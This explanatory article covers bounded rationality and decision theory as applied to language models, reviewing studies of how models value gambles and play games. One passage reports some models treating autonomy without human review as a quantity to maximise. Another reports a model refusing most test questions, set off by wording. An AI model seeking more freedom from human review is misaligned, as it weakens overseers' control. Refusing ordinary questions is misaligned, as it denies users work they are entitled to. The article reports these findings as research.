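# Bounded rationality in language-model reasoning: why models depart from utility maximisation

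## What do utility maximisation and bounded rationality mean for a language model?

Bounded rationality is decision-making shaped by limits on information, computation or available strategies. Economists and psychologists developed the idea to describe people, whose choices often differ from those of the ideal decision-maker in economic theory. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People use these models as advisers and increasingly as agents that buy, negotiate or run software for them. Researchers can compare a model's choices between gambles with those of an agent that maximises expected utility, and its moves in a game with a Nash equilibrium. Both benchmarks have exact definitions, but people can easily misapply the first by treating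 utility as another word for money.

### Expected value and expected utility

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its tests of language models with a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The expected value of an option is the probability-weighted average of its payoffs. The gamble's expected value is 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $0 = $10, twice the sure amount, so a risk-neutral chooser, who goes by expected value alone, takes the gamble.

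Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of how much each outcome is worth to the chooser:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁ and u(o₁) its utility. Suppose that for some chooser the utility of money is its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The sure $5 is then worth √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble 0.1 × √100 = 1. This chooser takes the $5. In fact the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good, is only $1, because √1 = 1. More generally, if utility is money raised to a power ρ, a form that Tak and colleagues also use, the gamble wins when ρ is above about 0.77 and the sure $5 wins below that. Both choosers maximise expected utility. Turning down a gamble with a higher expected value is therefore no evidence of irrationality when it happens once.

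The utilities come from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. This person compares a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery between the other two cities, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until the two options seem equally good. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4.

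### What the four axioms guarantee

This way of measuring utility assumes that people rank lotteries by expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, replaced that assumption in the 1940s with four conditions on preferences. Let A, B and C stand for outcomes or lotteries.

- Completeness: the chooser can compare any A and B, finding one at least as good as the other.
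- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one giving B with probability p and C otherwise.

They proved that a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the chooser does. The chooser doesn't need to know the function or calculate anything. The axioms also don't determine what is worth wanting, so someone who enjoys losing money can satisfy all four.

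Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. In a version of a puzzle devised by the French economist Maurice Allais in the early 1950s, a draw picks one of 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket, and a lottery that pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100 and nothing on ticket 1. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first case and the chance of $2,500 in the second. If the utility of winning nothing is set at zero, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No utility function, however risk-averse, fits both choices. Either choice alone is consistent with expected utility theory, so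 testing the theory requires examining choices in combination. Many people still see nothing irrational in this pair of choices, and decision theorists still disagree about whether rationality requires independence.

### Why cyclic preferences are costly

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a job offer in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the prestige outweighs a small difference in pay, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large. The dean charges $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. The candidate ends with the original contract and $60 less,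 and the dean can repeat the swaps.

A candidate who foresees the whole scheme can avoid this version. Knowing that the third swap would lead back to A at a loss, the candidate stops after the first and keeps C. But Gustafsson shows that a different order of offers exploits even a candidate with foresight. The dean first offers to settle on A for a fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if the candidate refuses again, the dean offers C in exchange for A. The candidate would accept that last offer, preferring C to A. Refusing B would therefore lead to C, so the candidate would take B, which they prefer to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B, and the candidate would rather pay for A, which they could have kept for free.

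All this assumes that the candidate holds the three preferences at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes that many experiments that seemed to find cyclic preferences in people compared choices made at different times, and people may have changed their minds in between.

### Nash equilibrium

In a game, a player's best choice depends on what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

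| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both cooperate, either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one defects, the other can move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing their choice alone, although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

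This argument holds only if the numbers are utilities. If each player cared about their combined score, mutual cooperation would be worth 6 to each, a lone defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating would be the better move whatever the other did. When a model cooperates, an experimenter therefore has to ask whether it failed to find the equilibrium or was in effect playing a game with different utilities.

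### Simon's objection

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon, who later coined the term "bounded rationality", criticised the classical model of choice as unrealistic. The model requires a person to attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently and know the probability of each outcome. Simon found no evidence that people do, or could do, these computations in situations of any complexity. He roughly estimated that, in the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100.

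Simon's alternative to utility maximisation was a chooser who looks for an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, without estimating what every later buyer might pay. Simon also proposed treating the chooser's own limits as givens of the problem, like the prices and the rules.

Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its best-known formulations, recognised a related difficulty. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory's axioms, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

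### Error against an ideal, or the best use of limited means

Two research traditions took up Simon's theme, and researchers in the two can reach opposite verdicts on the same choice. Those who follow the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky keep expected utility and probability theory as the standard and treat bounded rationality as systematic error against it. They explain that people rely on quick rules of thumb, which fail in predictable ways, and they have catalogued many of the resulting biases. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, complain that this work often leaves the underlying limits unspecified, so that any number of mental mechanisms would fit the label.

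The other tradition changes the standard. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from a perfectly rational agent, one whose actions have the highest expected utility out of all conceivable ways of responding to its environment. They then restrict the search to programs that a given machine can run:

best program = the *l* in L(M) that maximises V(*l*, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, E the range of environments it may face and V the average utility it obtains. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program achieves a V at least as high as any other program in L(M) would. The restriction to L(M) matters in chess, for example, where a program that searched to the end of the game for the perfect move would lose on time. But among the programs that fit on an ordinary computer, at least one must have the best expected score under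 tournament rules, even if nobody knows which.

Suppose a machine has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is 6 seconds, the second is the best choice by Russell and Subramanian's result. Its answer is worth at least 0.2 less than the ideal, but choosing it is not a mistake, because the third procedure would miss the deadline.

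Lieder and Griffiths carry the idea over to human thought under the name of resource-rational analysis. They look for the mental strategy with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and effort spent

among the strategies that a brain can execute. People do not solve this problem each time they decide, on their account. Evolution and learning have mostly solved it already and left behind simple rules. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a training reward for language models with the same form, in which the usefulness of written reasoning counts in the model's favour and its length counts against it.

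The danger is that a theorist who can freely choose how heavily to penalise computation can make almost any behaviour come out as optimal. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, whose predictions researchers then test against data. They leave open how resource-rational people are. Limits on computation can also change which strategies form an equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds, players without limits defect throughout, because defecting is the better choice in the last round, and therefore in the one before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines with sufficiently few internal states.

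### How a language model produces a choice

A language model makes decisions by generating text and has no separate component for making them. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The experimenter or another program then reads an action from the finished text, such as the word "gamble" or an instruction to place an order.

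Suppose that after the $5-or-$100 prompt a model gives "gamble" a probability of 0.7 and "sure" 0.3. Sampled directly, it takes the sure money in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. At 0.5 the share of "gamble" rises to about 84%, and near zero the model gambles every time. The model's choice therefore depends partly on a setting that the user or developer controls. To deal with this, Tak and colleagues vary the wording and the amounts, record how often a model picks the risky option, and fit a curve to the frequencies.

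Randomness of this sort can also look like irrationality. Suppose a model has the stable ranking A over B over C and gives the answer matching that ranking 60% of the time on each pair. If we ask about each pair once, the three answers will form a cycle in 24% of trials (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6). A single cycle in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that the underlying preferences are cyclic.

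The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text, and so learns what people tend to write about bets, bargains and games. Post-training is all later training, including tuning on instructions, human feedback and tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. A conversational model is trained for dialogue and usually answers without much preamble. A reasoning model has learned to first write a long chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem. The chain of thought affects the choice because its tokens become part of the input from which the model computes the answer. A model that has just written "0.1 × 100 = 10, which is more than 5" will give "gamble" a different probability from one that must answer at once.

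### Limits and inductive biases

A model may depart from a benchmark because of a limit, such as lacking a fact or being unable to carry out a long calculation with the computation available before it answers. An inductive bias is a built-in or learned tendency to favour some answers over others before the details of the case determine which is right. A model can have such a bias even when it is able to give the other answer.

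An older result shows both the distinction and how hard it is to apply. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was asked how many letters a list contained. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, although a list of 29 letters is no harder to count. Ku and colleagues attribute the gap to a bias towards the number 30, which is more common in ordinary text. This bias follows directly from training on next-token prediction. However, the 97% doesn't prove that GPT-4 could count to 30. It may have been unable to count that far and, because of the bias, answered "30" for any list of about that length.

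Choosing the sure $5 has even more possible explanations. A model might take it because it multiplied wrongly, because its training favours cautious answers, or because its choices fit a utility function under which $5 is the better option. Telling these apart requires testing many choices with different amounts, different wordings and more room to reason. If a change of wording reliably produces the other answer, the model was already able to give it. Failure under every prompt tried so far suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model can't.

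By the standard of bounded optimality, an agent with limits or biases can still be choosing optimally given its set-up. This holds even if it has few strategies to choose from, is biased towards a default policy that takes effort to override, or must use resources to think.

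## Do language models choose between gambles as expected utility theory says?

Experimenters measure how much a gamble is worth to a model by offering it many choices between the gamble and different sure amounts. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, used this method on models released up to late 2026 and found that most of the newest ones value gambles at close to their expected value. Their choices fit expected utility theory, with utility equal to the amount won. Other models are cautious, in ways that only sometimes fit the theory.

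### Measuring a certainty equivalent

The basic gamble in these tests pays 20 tokens with a probability of 50% and nothing otherwise. Tokens here are play money, not pieces of text. The sure alternative runs from 5 tokens to 15 in steps of one, which makes a ladder of eleven choices. Mikaelson and colleagues put each choice to a model 50 times and recorded how often it took the sure amount. That share should be near zero at 5 tokens and near one at 15. They then fitted a smooth curve to the shares:

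P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a − bx))

Here x is the sure amount, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the data. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, which is −a/b.

A risk-neutral model can score 9.5 on a gamble with an expected value of 10. It gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 11, but at 10 the two options are equally good, so either choice is consistent with risk neutrality. If the model always takes the sure amount at 10, the curve places its switch halfway between 9 and 10, whereas a model that always gambled at 10 would score 10.5. Other data suggest that models tend to settle ties in favour of the sure amount. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports 572 choices per model between options of equal expected value, in which GPT-5.2 gambled 28% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32%.

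### From caution to expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues ran the ladder on fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, with built-in reasoning modes switched off. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, the most risk-neutral result the ladder can measure. The smaller models' scores changed more erratically. The mini version scored 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation and 10.02 in the next, while the smallest GPT-5.4 model still scored 7.06. By GPT-5.6, all sizes were within half a token of the neutral mark.

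GPT-4.1's score of 7.57 is consistent with expected utility theory, for example if utility equals the number of tokens raised to the power 0.71. But no utility function can explain a change in a gamble's value when only the wording changes. To test for this, the researchers rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, including in the style of a legal document and a detective novel. In another 31 versions they added a sentence, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. They also swapped the order of the options, changed the answer format, and showed the sure amounts either together or one at a time.

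| Model | Repeated runs | Rewording | Added sentence | Option order | Together or one at a time | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The figures are in tokens, and lower numbers mean more stable choices. The column for repeated runs gives a standard deviation. The other columns give the largest gap between certainty equivalents, leaving out the most variable fifth of the rewordings and added sentences. Anthropic's Opus 5 is clearly the least stable of the four models, although one sentence in the paper describes it as the most stable.

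*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports a similar contrast between older and newer models. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, gambled on 83% of the trials where gambling had the higher expected value and 54% of the trials where it had the lower. GPT-5.2 gambled on 99% and 3% of these trials, respectively.

### Stakes, beneficiaries and realistic settings

The token game involves small numbers and no real-world detail. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested models with money, using gambles with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value, so the models didn't need to calculate it. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value at $10 million to avoid the risk. The share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from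 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. A model that was perfectly stable on the token ladder could therefore still depart from expected value when the sums were large.

Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of expected value at every stakes level. The prompt printed the expected value, which may largely explain this result, so it does not show that these models choose more rationally. In a separate set of bare dollar gambles, Llama 4 valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at only about $123, and Qwen3-8B preferred even the smallest sure amount offered to the gambles with the widest spread.

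The researchers also changed who would receive the tokens. Five of the nine models responded to this change, and all five were at least as cautious when choosing for a person as for any other recipient. The table shows certainty equivalents for three of these five and for GPT-5.6 Sol, which didn't respond to the change.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
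| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

This sort of sensitivity is compatible with expected utility theory, since tokens for a person and tokens for a machine are different outcomes. It may even be the better response, because the model's task was to estimate what the person would want, and most people are risk-averse.

Models differed more from one another in thirteen realistic scenarios, six about human affairs such as medicine and farming and seven about an AI system's own computing power, reach or autonomy. Most models stayed near expected value in most scenarios, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. In the autonomy scenario, one option lets the AI make a fixed number of decisions in every 100 without human review, and the other gives an even chance of 80 or 10. In one published reply, Opus 5 accepted a fixed 14 although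 it had worked out that the gamble averages 45. It wrote that expected autonomy wasn't the right thing to optimise. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol treated autonomy as a quantity to maximise and gambled. If Opus 5's stated reason really caused its choice, which Mikaelson and colleagues consider uncertain, the model was pursuing a different goal rather than failing to maximise expected autonomy.

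GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious in a scenario where they had to invest a teachers' pension fund for ten years. They chose between a fund with a certain annual return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. The researchers took the average of those two returns, 7%, as the neutral point. But a dollar growing at a certain 7% becomes $1.97 in ten years, while the risky fund turns it into 0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ $2.16 on average. A manager who cared only about expected final savings would reject any certain return below about 8%, so the models were even more cautious about savings than the published figures suggest.

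Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. They describe it as extremely risk-averse, but refusing to answer isn't the same as taking the sure amount. Their data suggest the wording set off the refusals. In the autonomy scenario, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested whether a model that is cautious in one kind of task is also cautious in others. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 100 people steered a drone through obstacles, assessed emergency patients and managed a portfolio. They also rated the danger in each case from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with the boldness of the resulting actions to distinguish underrating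 a danger from accepting it. Five of the six models kept nearly the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33, which could easily be chance with only six models. The case for a stable attitude therefore depends on excluding Grok 4. The tasks also don't state exact odds and payoffs, so they can't show whether the models or the people were maximising expected utility.

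### Does stability come from calculation?

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable and closer to risk-neutral because they compute the two expected values and pick the larger. A model that does this should give the same answer however the question is worded. In support, they found that early OpenAI models came closer to expected value when they could write out their reasoning or saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

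However, the models' written replies show that most of the older models could already calculate expected values. The researchers collected 13,538 replies in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value, and used other language models to classify the reasons. The replies came from an older and a newer model in each of seven families. All but three of these models stated an expected value in at least 93% of such replies. Miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of any model's lower-value choices, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. Several of the older models often let details of the scenario outweigh the numbers, and their successors did so less.

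OpenAI's models fit this account less well. GPT-4o, from 2024, stated an expected value in 54% of all its replies, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's models also show the clearest rise towards risk neutrality of any family in the study, and more frequent calculation could explain a good part of that rise.

Models can also be stable without following expected value. When the low outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as the closing of a bridge, models were cautious, and rewording moved their certainty equivalents by at most 6% of the ladder's length. When the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, their caution varied much more, with shifts of 15% to 24%. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the situation gives it one clear rule to apply, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value.

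### Reasoning models and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States on three pairs of gambles. Each pair had a version with gains and a version with losses.

| Option A | Expected value | Option B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
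| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

Some prompts stated the probabilities, and others gave a history of 20 or 100 past outcomes from each option. The researchers also varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they asked for. This made 324 questions, which each model answered ten times.

They then correlated each model's choices with those of a risk-neutral agent across all the questions. The frontier reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1. Four frontier conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were all below 0.5, and people were at 0.14. The conversational models didn't closely resemble people either, since the highest correlation between any frontier model and the human answers was 0.42. The figure for people is probably low partly because the gambles resemble classic problems that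 psychologists designed to draw people away from expected value.

All the frontier models behaved less like the risk-neutral agent when they were given histories of outcomes instead of stated probabilities. The change was large for conversational models and mostly modest for reasoning models. Many models came closer to expected value with 100 outcomes than with 20, so the length of the text probably wasn't the cause. Some change is reasonable, because a model can't tell from 20 outcomes whether a chance is 33% or 34%.

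To describe the choices in more detail, Ge and colleagues turned to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people treat risk. The standard version they fitted has four parameters. A gain of x has the value x^σ, and a loss of the same size has the value −λx^σ. A σ below 1 produces caution over gains, as square-root utility does, and a λ above 1 makes losses weigh more than gains. People also give a probability p the weight

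w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.8, for example, a 10% chance counts as about 14%. The fourth parameter, β, measures decisiveness. At zero the chooser picks at random, and at high values it almost always takes the option it values more.

When every outcome is a loss, choices depend only on the product of λ and β, so no amount of data can separate the two. Ge and colleagues therefore preferred a version with no λ and with separate values of β for gains and losses. With stated probabilities, this version gave people a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.79, much like most of the models. They differed in decisiveness, measured by β, which for gains was above 800 for all three frontier reasoning models, between 27 and 221 for the conversational ones, and 96 for people. But the standard version, fitted to the same human choices, gave a σ of 0.04 and a γ of 0.13, which would mean extreme caution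 and badly distorted probabilities. Because the two versions fit about equally well, parameters like these are weak evidence of what anyone prefers.

Ge and colleagues looked for the source of the difference in open models that come in both a conversational and a reasoning version. Qwen2.5-7B's mathematical version had a β of 1,000 for gains, the highest value the researchers allowed, compared with 57 for its conversational version. Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B showed the same pattern. In Olmo, the gap was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers. The conversational version started that stage from the reasoning version, so conversational training seems to have weakened a tendency the model already had. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key factor. But the paired versions may also differ in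 how much they write before answering, and only tests that switch thinking on and off in one model can separate that from training.

### Do larger models become more human-like?

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, report what looks like the opposite trend. They gave twelve models sixteen questions that psychologists had designed to expose human biases, and collected 100 answers to each. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely, and six concerned preferences. Newer and larger models were more accurate about beliefs, but their preferences were more like people's. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and mostly rational answers to all ten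 belief questions.

Bini and colleagues' study came out in January 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Claude 2 and 3, Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, and Llama 2 and 3. None is a reasoning model. The trend they found is therefore among earlier conversational models, and it is compatible with the later move towards expected value. Ge and colleagues found some sign of the same trend in their open models, where the larger ones tended to be both more human-like and closer to expected value.

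Differences in model generation and reasoning training could therefore plausibly explain the conflict, but the evidence can't yet separate the two. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was close to risk-neutral with its reasoning mode off, so a model doesn't need to reason at length before each choice to be nearly risk-neutral, though earlier reasoning training may still have mattered. The studies also measured different things. Bini and colleagues mostly looked for answers that violate expected utility theory, while Ge and colleagues measured distance from expected value. Putting the original sixteen questions to current models would be a more direct test. The newer trend also has exceptions, such as Claude Opus 5.

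Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. Telling the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by only about 4 percentage points. On three questions based on prospect theory, adding a summary of the human errors the theory describes, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points.

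### Which departures break the theory?

One of Bini and colleagues' questions illustrates a real violation of expected utility theory. In one version, the chooser receives $1,000 and then picks either a further $500 or an even chance of a further $1,000. In the other, the chooser receives $2,000 and then picks either a loss of $500 or an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second. No utility function over final wealth can explain that switch, but one can explain taking the sure option twice or gambling twice. Bini and colleagues count only taking the sure option twice as rational and classify gambling twice as "other". Their four main models never gave an "other" answer to this question, so the classification matters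 little in practice.

Ge and colleagues use a different kind of test, which compares choices about gains with choices about losses. Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so a chooser may treat them differently without contradiction. A cautious person could take the certain gain of 3,500 and also accept the certain loss of 3,500 to avoid an 80% chance of losing 5,000. Under the researchers' measure of framing, these choices would count as inconsistent, although they fit expected utility theory.

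Their correlations with expected value are a similarly weak test of rationality. An agent with square-root utility over the prizes would satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, yet it would choose Option B in all three pairs of gains and so disagree with the risk-neutral agent in two of them. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tests models on the St. Petersburg game, where expected value is an especially poor standard because it is infinite and people will pay only a finite sum to play. The low correlation for people in Ge and colleagues' study shows that they weren't risk-neutral, but the order of the options affected them much less than it affected the conversational models.

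An effect of order is harder to reconcile with expected utility theory, because the outcomes and probabilities stay the same. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied such effects in twelve models that had to choose between investments with a single token, which left no room for written calculation. All twelve were risk-averse. Their rankings of the investments were almost perfectly consistent, with hardly any cycles, but moving an option within the list, or adding a third option plainly worse than one already there, could change how strongly a model favoured an option. These shifts change the choice only when two options are nearly tied. The expected values are fairly close in two of Ge and colleagues' three pairs, which may make order effects look more serious than they would in choices with a clear winner.

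### Caution over ten dollars

Risk aversion can be a problem for expected utility theory when the stakes are small. At stakes of $10, Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the expected value, so it treated an even chance of $5 or $15 as worth about $9. The economist Matthew Rabin argued in 2000 that utility over total wealth can't sensibly explain this sort of caution. A few dollars barely change the total wealth of someone with ordinary savings, so their utility curve is nearly straight over that range. A person with $50,000 and square-root utility would value the gamble at about a hundredth of a cent less than $10.

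Suppose, all the same, that a chooser maximises expected utility over total wealth and would value this gamble at $9 however rich they were. Compared with having the $9, the gamble offers equal chances of losing $4 and gaining $6, and the two must balance. Because a cautious chooser values each extra dollar less, the $6 gain is worth at least six times the value of a dollar at the top of the range, and the $4 loss costs at most four times the value of a dollar at the bottom:

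6 × (value of a dollar at the top) ≤ 4 × (value of a dollar at the bottom)

The top and bottom are $10 apart, so a dollar must lose at least a third of its value each time the chooser becomes $10 richer.

If a dollar is worth 1 unit now, the next $10 are worth at most 10 units, the $10 after that at most 6.7, the $10 after that at most 4.4, and so on, so even an unlimited gain would add no more than 30 units. The value of a dollar also rises by at least half with every $10 lost, so losing $30 removes at least 10 + 15 + 22.5 = 47.5 units. This chooser would therefore refuse a coin toss that could lose them $30, however much they could win. The 5% that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up at the same stakes implies the same absurd refusal when the possible loss is $40.

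GPT-5.6 Sol's choices don't have this problem. It was risk-neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% at $10 million, compared with 6.7% for the person with $50,000 and square-root utility.

Rabin's argument applies only if utility depends on total wealth, and a language model has no savings to add the prize to. A model could instead have a utility for each prize taken alone, which the four axioms allow. A chooser with square-root utility of the prize gives up 6.7% at $10 and at any other stake, without absurd refusals. But it can value the same final $1,500 differently when the prompt presents it as a gain of $500 rather than a loss of $500, so it could make the switch that most people make in Bini and colleagues' question.

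## How does their play in games compare with equilibrium?

In games small enough to solve, the best models of 2026 play close to equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply to other equilibrium strategies, but people usually play something else, so a player who maximises expected utility against people often has to depart from equilibrium.

### Two models of imperfect play

In level-k reasoning, players stop thinking after a few steps. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and might choose at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, each player replies to a mixture of all the lower levels. Everyone above level 0 makes the best reply given their beliefs about the other players, but those beliefs may be wrong.

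Quantal response puts the error in the choice. Players take better actions more often, but not always:

P(a) = exp(λ × expected payoff of a) / sum of exp(λ × expected payoff) over all actions

At λ = 0 players choose at random, and as λ grows they approach the best reply. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's expected payoffs also account for the other players' errors. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns 1 + q more than cooperating if the other player cooperates with probability q. In equilibrium both players cooperate with the same probability, q = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 + q))), which is about 23% at λ = 1 and 4% at λ = 3. Purely selfish players can therefore cooperate fairly often by mistake.

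Sampling turns a language model's token scores into probabilities by the same formula as logit quantal response, with 1/temperature in place of the rationality parameter λ. But those scores needn't be proportional to payoffs, so sampling alone doesn't make a model a quantal responder.

### The guessing game

In the standard test of level-k reasoning, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, they average 50. Level 1 then guesses 33, level 2 guesses 22, and the next two levels guess 15 and 10. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the general rule:

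guess at level k = (2/3)ᵏ × 50

The guesses shrink towards 0, and everyone choosing 0 is the only Nash equilibrium when players may choose any number in the range. If everyone chose the same positive number, the target would be a third lower, and any player could win alone by choosing a slightly lower number.

These figures depend on what level-0 players do. If they averaged 60, levels 1 and 2 would guess 40 and 27. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) repeats an experiment that estimated people's starting beliefs from messages between teammates, so that the researchers didn't have to assume them.

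In the economist Rosemarie Nagel's original experiment, published in 1995, students averaged about 37 and nobody chose 0. If a large group averages 36, the target is two-thirds of that, or 24, so a player who expects that average should guess about 24. A player who guesses 0, the equilibrium, misses by 24 and loses to anyone who guessed above 0 and below 48. Zero is the best guess only for a player who expects almost everyone else to choose it.

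People adjust their play to their opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) found in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* that people in a laboratory experiment with cash prizes chose lower numbers against language models than against other people.

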